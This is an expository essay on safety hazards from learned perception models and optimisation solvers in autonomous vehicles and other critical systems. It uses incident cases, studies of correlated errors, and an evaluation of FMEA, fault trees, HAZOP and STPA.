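Waymo finished updating its software on 17 November 2025. By 1 December, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 20 violations since the start of the school year, and a spokesperson told CBS News that the twentieth citation came after the update (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). In an earlier case, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

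NHTSA reopened the matter in 2026 to examine whether the repair had worked in 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under examination occurred after the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The later incidents could mean that the repair was incomplete, or that the recall filing described only one of several mechanisms. NHTSA has asked for answers on both points.

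Waymo knew of no injuries from these incidents when it announced the recall. The company claims 91 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that two independent analyses support the view that its cars are safer than human drivers. A good overall safety record can still hide a rare failure, just as an average test score can.

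A Waymo car also struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. NHTSA opened a separate investigation, but that alone does not show that any component failed.

### What incident records leave out

None of these road cases shows how much a learned model contributed to the failure. To find out, investigators would have to replay the recorded sensor data with one component's output corrected and everything else unchanged. For Tempe, they could set the classification to "pedestrian" from the first detection and see whether the old software braked. The closest evidence is Uber's statement to the NTSB, reported by Fortune (2019), that its revised system would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. But Uber had changed many parts of the system by then, so even if the claim is accurate, it doesn't show which change mattered.

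Regulators also depend heavily on companies for the facts. By the morning after the San Francisco collision, Cruise's leaders knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian, and more than 100 employees knew before the company met regulators that day. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video in those meetings, but that poor internet connections probably disrupted it in three of them and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later. A television station and two school districts made the Waymo incidents public. NHTSA reasoned that cars covering two million miles a week had probably done the same thing before without anyone reporting it.

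Public accounts of solver failures are scarce, partly because a planner that misses its deadline and recovers in the next cycle usually has no witnesses, unlike a car that passes a school bus. The shuttle failures are on record because NASA's staff investigated them thoroughly and Goodman wrote them up more than a decade later. The failure of MISO's estimator became public because two governments investigated a blackout. Without the blackout, a forgotten switch and two wrong line statuses would probably have remained an internal matter.

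Solver failures may also have gone unnoticed in other cases. In Tempe, Uber's system planned a manoeuvre around the woman 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later that manoeuvre was no longer possible. The NTSB's timeline does not show whether an optimiser had computed the plan. Goodman describes a burn on the 1995 shuttle mission STS-69 that used 4.3 times the predicted propellant because an Apollo-era algorithm had a limitation that newer staff didn't know about. He does not say whether the algorithm was iterative, so it is unclear whether this counts as a solver failure.

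The small number of public cases is therefore weak evidence either way about how often solvers fail. Solvers may rarely fail, or people may catch their failures in time or record them as something else. Telling these possibilities apart would require counts of both runs and failures. At one run every five minutes, MISO's estimator would run about 105,000 times a year, but the Task Force's account covers a single afternoon.

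## How do these hazards differ from conventional software faults?

Conventional software can also cause harm on hardware that works perfectly. FirstEnergy's alarm software, which failed unnoticed during the 2003 blackout, was neither a solver nor a learned model. But engineers make assumptions about conventional software that hold less well for the other two kinds of component:

| | Conventional software | Learned component | Solver-based component |
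|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a full specification? | Usually a written one, with gaps | No, only examples and a general aim | Yes for the mathematical problem, which may misdescribe the world |
| Can engineers trace an error to a place in the code? | Usually | Seldom | Usually for a wrong answer, less often for a search that takes too long |
| Do developers expect errors at a known rate? | No, they treat each known error as a defect | Yes | They expect some searches to fail, but treat wrong answers as defects |
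| Does a repair stay local? | Often | Seldom | A new constraint leaves the others in force, but a new version can affect any search |
| Does a redundant copy help? | A separately written one helps somewhat | A separately trained one helps somewhat | A different solver helps against solver bugs, but not against a wrong model |

One objection is that these are differences of degree. Written requirements also have gaps, large conventional programs fail through interactions that are very hard to untangle, and programmers who work separately make the same mistakes. If so, the existing safety methods don't need replacing, but applying them will take more effort. The objection is strongest on redundancy, where experiments on written programs and trained networks gave similar results, and weakest on repairs.

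### Specifications

A rule such as "brake when the gap is shorter than the stopping distance" lets testers work out the correct output for any speed and gap. Nobody can write such a rule for a pedestrian detector, because a pedestrian can't be defined in terms of pixels. The National Academies therefore describe a set of training examples as the learned component's specification. The examples give the right answer only for the images in that set, so a tester has to ask a person what any other image shows.

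A vehicle's solver-based planner has a more exact specification than most conventional programs. The constraints and objective determine which plans are acceptable and which is best, and a short program can check whether a plan meets the constraints. That check cannot detect whether the constraints leave out something on the road.

Gaps in training data are harder for a reviewer to find than gaps in written requirements, though the latter can be just as dangerous. Uber's test car discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed because its designers had chosen that behaviour, and a reviewer could have read that rule and objected to it. When a training set of 50,000 clips contains too few trucks hauling trees, there is no written rule to review, so the reviewer has to think of such trucks unprompted.

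### Tracing an error

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, ran a million tests on each of 27 separately written programs. One program failed 1,297 tests because of a single wrong letter, an "i" where the programmer needed a "j". The researchers located and corrected all 45 faults that the tests revealed.

When a detector misses a pedestrian, there is usually no single error, such as a mistyped letter in the code, for engineers to find. They can record every multiplication, but the miss comes from millions of parameters acting together, none of which is wrong by itself. The National Academies list tracing an error back to the training data, or to use outside the intended conditions, as a research need. Engineers can sometimes find and change the cause, as they could with the shared number scale that disabled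 the cucumber detector.

A solver's wrong answer normally has a cause in the model or the code, but a search that fails to finish can be harder to explain. SMT solvers handle statements about "every $x$" by substituting particular terms. This can produce further terms to substitute, so solvers limit how many generations of terms they create. *A Deeper Look at Depth* (2026) shows that the generation number a solver gives a term can depend on the order in which it explores branches, and that this can decide whether the solver succeeds. The paper distinguishes these cases from simple bugs, though it also traces their cause and adds to the solver Z3 a more stable way of counting generations.

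Faults in conventional software can also take a long time to find. The space shuttle's targeting routine passed tests at several sites before it failed in orbit. But engineers traced that failure to a particular function call, which they could repair. With a learned component, they can often trace a failure only to a group of similar images on which the model does badly, and the usual remedy is to retrain the whole model.

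### Error rates

Developers of conventional software try to fix every error they know about, or at least record it as a defect, but developers of a learned object detector release it knowing that it will miss some objects. The National Academies say that learned components will never be perfect and that the surrounding system has to allow for this.

A known error rate looks useful, because engineers already put hardware failure rates into their risk calculations. It can mislead badly if they also assume that the errors are independent. Suppose a detector misses 3 percent of pedestrians in a frame-by-frame test, and the car will hit someone only if the detector misses that person in ten frames in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability is

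$$0.03^{10} \approx 6\times10^{-16}.$$

If the detector instead misses the same 3 percent of people in every frame, the probability is 3 percent. The test gives the same score in both cases.

Many cases lie between these two. Suppose the detector always misses a share $q$ of people and misses everyone else independently with probability $r$ per frame. Then

$$\text{misses per frame} = q + (1-q)\,r, \qquad \text{ten misses in a row} = q + (1-q)\,r^{10}.$$

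Unless $q$ is extremely small, the second quantity is almost exactly $q$. A frame-by-frame score of 3 percent shows only that $q$ is at most 3 percent. If the car meets two people an hour whom it will hit unless it detects them within a particular second, the same score is compatible with all of these failure rates:

| Pattern of misses | Ten in a row | Collisions per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Independent in every frame | $6\times10^{-16}$ | about $10^{-15}$ |
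| 0.1% of people always missed, other misses independent | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| The same 3% of people always missed | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The first rate is far below the SIL 4 ceiling of $10^{-8}$ dangerous failures per hour, and the other two are far above the SIL 1 ceiling of $10^{-5}$.

Real detectors show both patterns. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that a detector will probably repeat its mistake on the same object in the same surroundings. But *Failing to Learn* (2017) points out that detectors also flicker between frames.

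The number of consecutive missed detections matters because of how the rest of the car uses detections. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. Shorter gaps can also be dangerous. In the simulations of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3 percent of the motorway runs ended in a collision. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as new and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. *The missing link* (2021) proposes that a safety case for perception should include an explicit formula linking single-frame errors to the sequences that cause hazards.

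The same problem affects the National Academies' comparison of ImageNet accuracy with the failure rates required of critical systems. Besides the difference in units, getting from one figure to the other takes several steps:

$$\text{dangerous failures per hour} = \text{critical encounters per hour} \times P(\text{error lasts too long}) \times P(\text{nothing else prevents harm}).$$

ImageNet accuracy provides none of these three numbers, and it counts confusing two breeds of dog as much as any other error. Even on driving data, most errors may matter little. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) scored errors by measures such as how hard a car would have to brake because of a missed object. On two driving datasets, 65 to 93 percent of the errors fell below their chosen thresholds. The effect of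 an error also depends on the driving software. *PEM* (2023) notes that one planner may handle false alarms well and wrong labels badly, while another does the reverse. A 3 percent benchmark error can therefore overstate or understate the danger.

Conventional programs have error rates too. Knight and Leveson's programs had each passed 200 acceptance tests, yet on average each failed about 700 of the next million tests. Correcting the programs' 45 faults removed those failures, whereas a detector's developers cannot remove its last 3 percent of misses one by one. Solvers resemble learned components in that their designers expect some searches to run out of time, and these failures also tend to cluster in difficult situations.

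### Repairs

Correcting the wrong letter in Knight and Leveson's program could change only results that depended on that function call, whereas retraining a detector can change any of its parameters, and so its output on any image. Suppose the old version found 9,700 of 10,000 test objects and the new one finds 9,800. It may have gained 100 and lost none, or gained 250 and lost 150. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls each such loss, where the old model was right and the new one is wrong, a negative flip.

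Such losses are common in language models. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of openly available models. On one set of programming tasks, the old versions solved between 121 and 296 problems, depending on the model, and the new versions failed on 17 to 40 of those. These were major releases rather than narrow repairs, and writing programs is different from detecting pedestrians, but the result shows why a better average score is not enough reason to install an update in a car.

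*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that retraining on the old and new data together still produces many negative flips. Average performance on the old tasks doesn't reveal all of these flips. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) explains that a model can keep or improve its average and still get cases wrong that it used to get right.

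Predicting the losses would let developers test the right cases, but it is difficult. Sheng and Lu compared several warning signs, such as low confidence and disagreement between versions, and none was best for every task and update. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (2026) tried to calculate which facts a small language model would forget during an update. Five predictions failed on new data. Forgetting a fact required a parameter change about 18 times as large as any for which the researchers had validated their approximation.

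Failures in learned models are somewhat predictable. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) found that which images were fragile was partly consistent between two training runs of the same image classifier with different random seeds, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.59. A list of fragile images from one run should therefore help in testing the next, though it would miss many. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) found that making a model forget chosen examples mainly damages its answers on nearby ones. But "nearby" refers to the model's internal representation, so two images that look unrelated to an engineer may be neighbours.

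Changing a constraint in a solver-based planner can alter many plans at once. If designers increase the required distance to pedestrians from 2 to 2.5 metres, a self-driving car may brake earlier on thousands of streets. Every plan that a correct solver accepts will still satisfy all the other constraints, but retraining a learned model offers no comparable guarantee.

Changes to the solver itself are less predictable. Tightening SCIP's tolerance removed many false solutions but lengthened its searches. *Sundance* (2026) reports that upgrading the solver Z3 from version 4.12.5 to 4.16.0 in Verus, a tool that uses Z3 to prove properties of programs, broke proofs in Verus's standard library, its tests and six other projects. Even rewriting a problem without changing its meaning can have this effect. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*,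 found that solving time varied significantly between equivalent versions of a problem in all three software domains they studied, and varied more for problems that took longer on average. A team can avoid surprises from upgrades by keeping the same solver version, but then it keeps that version's bugs.

Repairs to conventional software can also cause new failures. The shuttle is the best example, because the failures on STS-49 and before STS-51 both followed from earlier repairs. But engineers could list and examine every use of the library function they corrected, even though they missed the one that mattered. Engineers can't make such a list for a retrained network, so they have to test the whole component again after every update.

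### Redundant copies

Running an identical copy of a program on a second computer protects against a broken computer but not a systematic fault, because both copies will fail on the same input. N-version programming is meant to avoid this. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a voter compares the outputs. Knight and Leveson cite the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310, which ran two programs and disconnected if their outputs differed by too much.

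The two researchers tested whether such programs fail independently, using 27 programs written by students at two universities. The programs used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Given their individual failure rates, more than one program should have failed on about 126 of the million tests if the failures were independent. More than one failed on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two tests. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited.

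About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson thought none of these shared faults came from flaws in the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had originally concluded only that N-version programming might still work, but could be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts.

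In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI coding agents in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. In 429 of a million tests, more than one program failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many programs made the same mistake when finding the smallest circle containing three points. They computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be enormous if the points lie almost in a line.

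Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. Much of this was because 27 of the 48 programs had no failures on their own, so 10,296 of those groups contained at least two flawless programs, which the third could not outvote.

Trained networks also share errors. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or small photographs. Even when the two networks had different training images, architectures and starting parameters, the correlation between their errors was 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. Using different training images reduced the correlation most, while changing the architecture made almost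 no difference. If each network fails with a small probability $p$ and the correlation is $\rho$, both fail with probability

$$p_{\text{both}} \approx \rho\,p + p^2.$$

If two networks each fail with probability $p = 0.001$ and their failures are independent, both will fail in one case in a million. A correlation of 0.01 makes this eleven times as frequent, and a correlation of 0.58 makes it about 580 times as frequent.

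*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures the benefit of voting as a share of the benefit that independent failures would give. For two equally good networks that cause harm only when both are wrong, this share is exactly $1-\rho$. The second network therefore provides 42 percent of the benefit expected under independence on letters and 35 percent on photographs.

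More realistic detectors behave similarly. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested pairs of detectors on images from a driving simulator, counting both missed objects and false alarms as errors. Their results also show the most that two independent detectors with the same total number of errors would get wrong together:

| Pair | Both wrong | At most, if independent |
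|---|---|---|
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 3.9% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 3.4% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n | 15.6% | 4.1% |

The last pair, two detectors from the same family, shared the most errors. Five different detectors were all wrong in 4.4 percent of cases, while YOLOv8n alone was wrong in 19.4 percent. But a car has to combine their outputs without knowing which one is right. By majority vote, the five scored 0.559 on a standard accuracy measure, less than the 0.588 of the best single detector.

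These figures support the sceptic. Separately trained networks share many errors with one another, as do separately written programs, and in both cases a second version still helps. The experiments cannot show whether networks or programs share more errors, because the networks failed on 10 percent or more of their inputs and the programs on well under 1 percent. Further tests cannot easily settle whether two versions are independent enough for the most demanding uses. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the low failure rates these uses require.

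Different sensors may help more than different networks. When Gottschalk and colleagues gave each network a different view of the same three-dimensional digit, the correlation between the networks' errors fell further, though not enough to treat the errors as independent. For a planner, a second solver from another developer can expose bugs in the first, as the comparisons of Z3 and cvc5 did. But if the constraints given to both solvers omit the cyclist, both can return a plan that hits the cyclist.

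## Do established hazard analysis methods find these hazards?

Hazard analysis is meant to find problems, such as a planner's constraints leaving out cyclists, before the car goes into service. Engineers systematically examine a design for ways it could reach a hazardous state and write requirements to prevent them. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on products that contain learned models, distinguishes forward analysis, which starts with a possible mistake in one component and traces its consequences, from backward analysis, which starts with a hazard and looks for its causes.

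Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) work forwards from causes to effects, while fault tree analysis works backwards from effects to causes. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the newest of the four, examines the commands that one part of a system gives to another.

The example for all four is again the car with the learned pedestrian detector and the optimising planner, travelling at 50 km/h on a city street.

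### Failure modes and effects analysis

In an FMEA, a team lists a system's components and the ways each one can fail, which it calls failure modes. For each mode, it records the causes, the effect on the whole system, and anything that would prevent or reveal the failure. It then rates the severity of the effect, how often the failure occurs and how hard it is to detect, typically from 1 to 10. Multiplying the three ratings gives a risk priority number, and the team deals with the highest numbers first. With made-up ratings, part of the car's table might be:

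| Component | Failure mode | Effect | Severity × occurrence × detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Misses a pedestrian for a full second | Car does not brake | 10 × 3 × 8 = 240 |
| Detector | Reports a pedestrian who is not there | Car brakes hard for nobody | 6 × 5 × 3 = 90 |
| Planner | Returns no plan in time | Brakes receive no new command | 9 × 2 × 2 = 36 |
| Brakes | Lose hydraulic pressure | Car cannot stop | 10 × 1 × 2 = 20 |

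The table helps the team look in the right place, but "misses a pedestrian" is too broad. The cause could be dark clothing, hidden legs or a new camera, and each needs a different remedy. The team can draw on long experience of how hydraulic parts fail when it analyses the brakes, but it has to identify the detector's specific failures itself, such as missing a pedestrian whose legs are behind a parked car.

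The planner's row covers a missing answer, but not a plan that passes a pedestrian at exactly two metres when the distance estimate is wrong by 0.2 metres. In that case, neither component has failed. FMEA also treats failures one at a time. In the Tempe crash, the harm came from the combination of the classifier's changing labels and the rule that discarded an object's earlier positions. A team that rated them separately might have given both low numbers.

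Multiplying the ratings can also lead the team to deal with a moderate problem before a deadly one. A failure rated 10 for severity and 2 on the other two scales gets a score of 40, while a failure rated 4 on all three gets 64.

In *The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025) analyse the process that produces the network, so they don't need a list of the network's failure modes. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks. They divide development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the model in service, and supply a table already filled in with failure modes, causes and good practices. For example, slow data collection can leave a model trained on the wrong season, so a request for data should specify the season. A test set derived from the training data can make the model look more reliable than it is, so the team should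 collect a separate one.

A team could use this table as a checklist, and it addresses several causes of learned components' errors. Some of the pairings are weak. One entry lists checks for accuracy and completeness as the response to delays in importing data, but these checks would not make the data more current. A team also cannot use the method to predict which pedestrians the finished detector will miss. Schmitt and colleagues say the method's benefits still need to be demonstrated on an example.

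The same idea would suit a solver-based planner, although the table does not cover one. The steps would include writing the constraints, choosing units, setting tolerances and handling each status the solver can return. A review of the units step could catch a dose limit written in grams instead of micrograms.

Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, extend FMEA in another direction, by including outputs that cause harm without being failures. They compare an output's error with three separate limits, one for accuracy, one for meeting the requirements and one for safety. An output can be within the first two and outside the third. They also separate performance that matches what developers saw in validation from performance that nobody anticipated. This gives four "hazard contribution modes":

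| | Accurate | With error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | A car correctly locates old lane markings that no longer apply | Sensor errors make a lane boundary seem farther away than it is |
| Unexpected | A drone banks left to avoid an oncoming aircraft, although the rules of the air require both to bank right | A detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background |

Developers can largely prevent the expected modes, for instance by adding known dangerous conditions to the training data or penalising them in the loss function. For the unexpected modes, Smith and colleagues rely more on detecting and containing the problem in operation. However, once a team has written "dark clothing" in its table, that case becomes an expected one. The team can use the unexpected row as a reminder to provide detection and containment, but not to find out what else will go wrong.

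The "accurate" column improves on ordinary FMEA and fits solvers well. Smith and colleagues define an accurate output as a globally optimal one, so the column includes an optimal plan that makes a vehicle hit a cyclist because the constraints left the cyclist out. They say that the modes also apply beyond learned components and that the list is incomplete. Their paper illustrates the modes with examples but does not test whether teams that use them find more hazards.

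### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with one event that the designers want to prevent. Analysts write its possible causes beneath it, joined by OR if any one is enough and by AND if they must occur together. They break each cause down in the same way until they reach causes that need no further analysis.

Suppose the car also has a radar that can detect pedestrians. The top event $T$ is that the car does not brake for a pedestrian in its path, and a small tree for it is

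$$T = (A \text{ and } B) \text{ or } C \text{ or } D,$$

where $A$ means that the camera's detector misses the person for a full second, $B$ that the radar misses them too, $C$ that the planner returns no usable plan, and $D$ that the brakes fail. Even without numbers, the tree shows that the planner can cause the event alone, whereas the camera and radar have to fail together. The team should therefore plan what the car does when the planner fails.

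With numbers, the tree also gives a probability. If $A$ has probability $10^{-3}$ per encounter, $B$ $10^{-2}$, $C$ $10^{-5}$ and $D$ $10^{-8}$, and all are independent, then

$$P(T) \approx 10^{-3}\times10^{-2} + 10^{-5} + 10^{-8} \approx 2\times10^{-5}.$$

The first term depends heavily on the detector and radar failing independently, which is doubtful for the same reasons as with redundant networks. Suppose 1 percent of encounters happen in heavy rain, where the detector misses 5 percent of people and the radar misses half. Their average miss rates can stay the same, but they now fail together in about $2.5\times10^{-4}$ of encounters, 25 times as often as if they were independent. Analysts can add rain to the tree as a common cause if they think of it.

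The planner's failure probability is just as hard to obtain. Suppose the solver misses its deadline in one cycle out of 100,000, or 3.6 times in ten hours of driving. If those ten hours contain one emergency lasting ten cycles, and half of the missed deadlines fall within it, the planner fails in 18 percent of the emergency cycles. The tree requires this emergency failure rate, but ordinary driving logs give only the overall rate. On STS-49, for instance, the shuttle's targeting routine did not fail until the critical burn, when it failed repeatedly.

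A fault tree also contains only the causes that analysts put in it. The missing constraint for cyclists gets a branch only if an analyst already suspects it. Such causes are easier to suspect after an accident, and *Safety* suggests using accident reports on similar systems as starting points. For Tempe, the event "the system fails to predict that a crossing person will enter the lane" would have two causes beneath it, "the label keeps changing" and "a label change discards earlier positions", joined by AND. The AND shows that correcting either cause would block this route to the accident.

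### Hazard and operability studies

HAZOP dates from the 1960s and is a structured form of team brainstorming. The team divides a system into parts and lists the parameters that describe how each part should behave. It then combines every parameter with a set of guide words, such as "no", "more" and "late", and asks what each combination would mean, what could cause it and what would follow. For the car, this might give:

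| Guide word | Detector's list of pedestrians | Planner's commands |
|---|---|---|
| No | Empty, although someone is in the road | No command arrives |
| More | Includes someone who is not there | Braking so hard that the car behind cannot stop |
| Less | Two people appear as one | Braking too gentle to stop in time |
| Part of | Positions without speeds | Braking without the steering the plan also needs |
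| Other than | A pedestrian appears as a cyclist | Steering where the car should brake |
| Late | Someone appears only after stepping out | A plan based on positions from 300 milliseconds ago |

The HAZOP guide words reveal more hazards than the FMEA did. "Part of", for example, prompts the team to consider a plan that is safe only if the car carries out all of it. But HAZOP looks for deviations from intended behaviour, and the detector has no complete specification of that behaviour. A team might say that the detector should list everyone within 60 metres, but they would then have to decide whether that includes a child in a pushchair, a person on a poster, or someone visible only as a reflection in a shop window. Answering such questions is useful, but a team could never list them all.

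The stated intention for the planner is to minimise the objective within the constraints, and an optimal plan does not deviate from that. When the team calls a plan's braking "too gentle", it is comparing the plan with what a sensible driver would do, which the mathematical problem may not express.

*CV-HAZOP*, by Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, applies the guide words to the scene and the camera instead of concentrating on the output. It models computer vision as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, reflects off objects and reaches a sensor, and an algorithm interprets the result. The paper counts anything that loses information along the way as a hazard, meaning a triggering condition rather than a dangerous state of the system.

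They described seven parts of this model with 52 parameters, such as the transparency of the medium and the particles in it. Seven of their guide words were standard, and another ten covered relationships in space and time. For instance, they interpreted "no" as a surface that reflects no light, and "faster" as an object that moves more quickly than expected. The 52 parameters and 17 guide words made 884 combinations. Some had several meanings and others had none, so the team ended up with 947 entries. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report elsewhere that nine experts spent a year on the work.

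Zendel and colleagues then used the list to check which difficulties appear in existing test datasets for stereo vision, which estimates distance from two images. Six stereo algorithms performed worse than their own average where those difficulties occurred. The entries therefore describe real problems, at least for that task, and a developer of a pedestrian detector could use them to plan test images. But each entry starts from a single deviation, and testing every pair, such as fog with a dark coat, would mean covering almost 448,000 pairs.

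*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) uses SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer systems that has only five guide words: omission, commission (doing something when it is not wanted), early, late and value. The paper applies SHARD to MammoBot, a prototype with two robot arms that hold patients with limited upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray. The robot estimates the patient's posture from thermal images and plans a path for its arms.

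The team treated posture estimation and path planning as steps that each deliver a service to the next, so the analysis works the same way whether a learned model, a solver or conventional code carries them out. Wrong values, such as an incorrect posture or a path at the wrong scale, consistently received high hazard ratings. Timing errors were especially common where the robot, patient and radiographer had to coordinate. Based on this analysis and an STPA of the users' actions, the team tightened all 19 original requirements and added eight. One change makes the robot wait until the posture has been stable for a minimum time before helping the patient move.

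That requirement protects the patient if the posture estimate flickers, whatever the cause, but not if the estimate is steadily wrong. The guide word "value" does not help identify which patients would be affected by a steadily wrong estimate. The findings also rest on a model of the procedure and on expert judgement, since no clinic has used the robot yet.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

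Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, treats accidents as failures to control a system adequately, which can happen even when every component works. The analysis team first identifies the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. It then draws the control structure, showing which parts command which others and what feedback they receive. The team looks for commands that would be unsafe in some context, works out how each could come about, and writes constraints to prevent them.

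In the car, the planner is the controller, braking is one of its control actions, and the detector's list is its feedback. The standard questions lead to unsafe control actions like these:

| Question | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| What if the planner doesn't give the command? | It does not brake for a pedestrian in the car's path |
| What if it gives the command? | It brakes hard on a clear road with a truck close behind |
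| What if the timing or order is wrong? | It brakes when the car can no longer stop in time |
| What if the command ends too soon or lasts too long? | It releases the brakes because a detection disappears for half a second |

The team then asks how the first of these could occur. The detector might miss the person. The solver might run out of time and leave the previous command in force. The penalty for coming too close might be so low that the planner gives priority to a smooth ride, or the planner might have no constraint for that kind of road user. Only the first two causes resemble failures, so an FMEA would probably have missed the others.

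STPA also handles sequences of commands well. The planner might keep switching between passing a box on the left and on the right, with each plan safe on its own. This problem has no obvious place in a table of component failures, but in an STPA it appears as a steering command that ends too soon.

The method does not estimate likelihood, so a scenario that might occur every day has the same standing in the list as one that might occur once in a century. For the detector, the analysis also tends to stop at "misses the pedestrian". A constraint such as "the detector must report every pedestrian in the car's path" is correct, but nobody knows how to build a network that satisfies it.

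*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) uses simulation to fill part of this gap for policies trained by reinforcement learning, which have no internal control structure to draw. The procedure divides the mission into phases, identifies unsafe actions in each, and disturbs the simulation to see when those actions occur. Developers use the results to set operating limits or to change the reward and the training scenarios, then repeat the analysis.

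They demonstrated it on a simulated delivery drone that had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. In the obstacle-avoidance phase, they identified four unsafe actions: failing to avoid an obstacle, avoiding one that isn't there, reacting too late, and reacting with too little force. They then added wind:

| Wind speed | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
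| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

Replacing the single tree with a group of three cut the success rate in still air to 90 percent. The flight paths showed that most failures in wind involved avoiding the obstacle too weakly or too strongly. A developer can act on these specific findings, and an ordinary STPA would not have produced the percentages.

The conclusion that the drone is safe to use in winds up to 4.5 m/s is much less convincing. Even in still air, the drone came closer to the tree than the permitted 0.25 metres, which is one of the hazards listed in the analysis. Senczyszyn and colleagues used 20 runs for the baseline. If the 95 percent success rate also comes from 20 runs, one of them failed, and the true failure rate could be as high as 22 percent (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). They changed the reward and added training in wind, but left the retraining results for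 a later publication.

Testing all the disturbances together would take far longer. The procedure lists eight kinds, including sensor noise, delays and fog. With five levels of each, there are 390,625 combinations, and running each one 20 times would take almost eight million runs. The paper reports testing only wind and the arrangement of obstacles, and acknowledges that this kind of testing can miss rare cases.

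### Guide words for solvers

HAZOP's standard guide words suit quantities such as flow and pressure, and SHARD's suit messages between programs. Neither set has words for the kinds of answer a solver can give. The list below is an original proposal, not a published standard, and other lists for solvers may exist. Its first five entries are based on those kinds of answer, and the last two on what can go wrong in the system around the solver.

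| Guide word | Question for each use of a solver | Example in the car |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | What does the system do if the search breaks down? | The program reads a list of zeros as "do not brake" |
| Late | What happens if the answer arrives after the deadline? | The car follows an old plan for 1.4 metres per missed cycle |
| Infeasible | What does the system do if no solution exists, or if the solver wrongly reports this? | Someone steps out too close, and the car has no plan for braking anyway |
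| Within tolerance but unsafe | Could an answer that the solver accepts still cause harm? | The plan keeps two metres from an estimated position that is wrong |
| Abruptly different | Could a tiny change in the input, or a second run, give a very different answer? | The car alternates between the left and right of a box |
| Stale | Could an old answer look like a new one? | The planner has stopped, and the display still shows its last plan |
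| Incomplete | What is missing from the constraints or the objective? | The planner has no constraint for cyclists |

A team would go through the list for each place where the system calls a solver, recording causes, effects and safeguards as in any HAZOP. In SHARD's terms, "no answer" is an omission, "late" is still "late", and nearly everything else would fall under "value". The list mainly splits "value" into questions with different remedies. For example, more computing power may help with a late answer but not with an infeasible problem.

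"Incomplete" is the weakest entry, because the team must look for something missing without knowing what it is. The team can narrow the search by comparing the constraints with existing lists. If the detector has a class for cyclists but no constraint mentions them, comparing the constraints with the detector's classes reveals the gap. If the detector has no such class either, the team could still find the gap by working through the road users named in traffic law.

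The list's entries match the documented solver failures. The shuttle's routine gave no answer, and the grid operator MISO had an incomplete model and then stale results. This match is poor evidence that the list works, because the list was written with those cases in mind. A better test would use failures that were not used to write it.

### How complete are the findings?

*Safety* points out that no method can guarantee that a team has found every hazard. The result depends on the team's expertise and imagination, and studies that compare methods give only a partial idea of how much a typical analysis misses.

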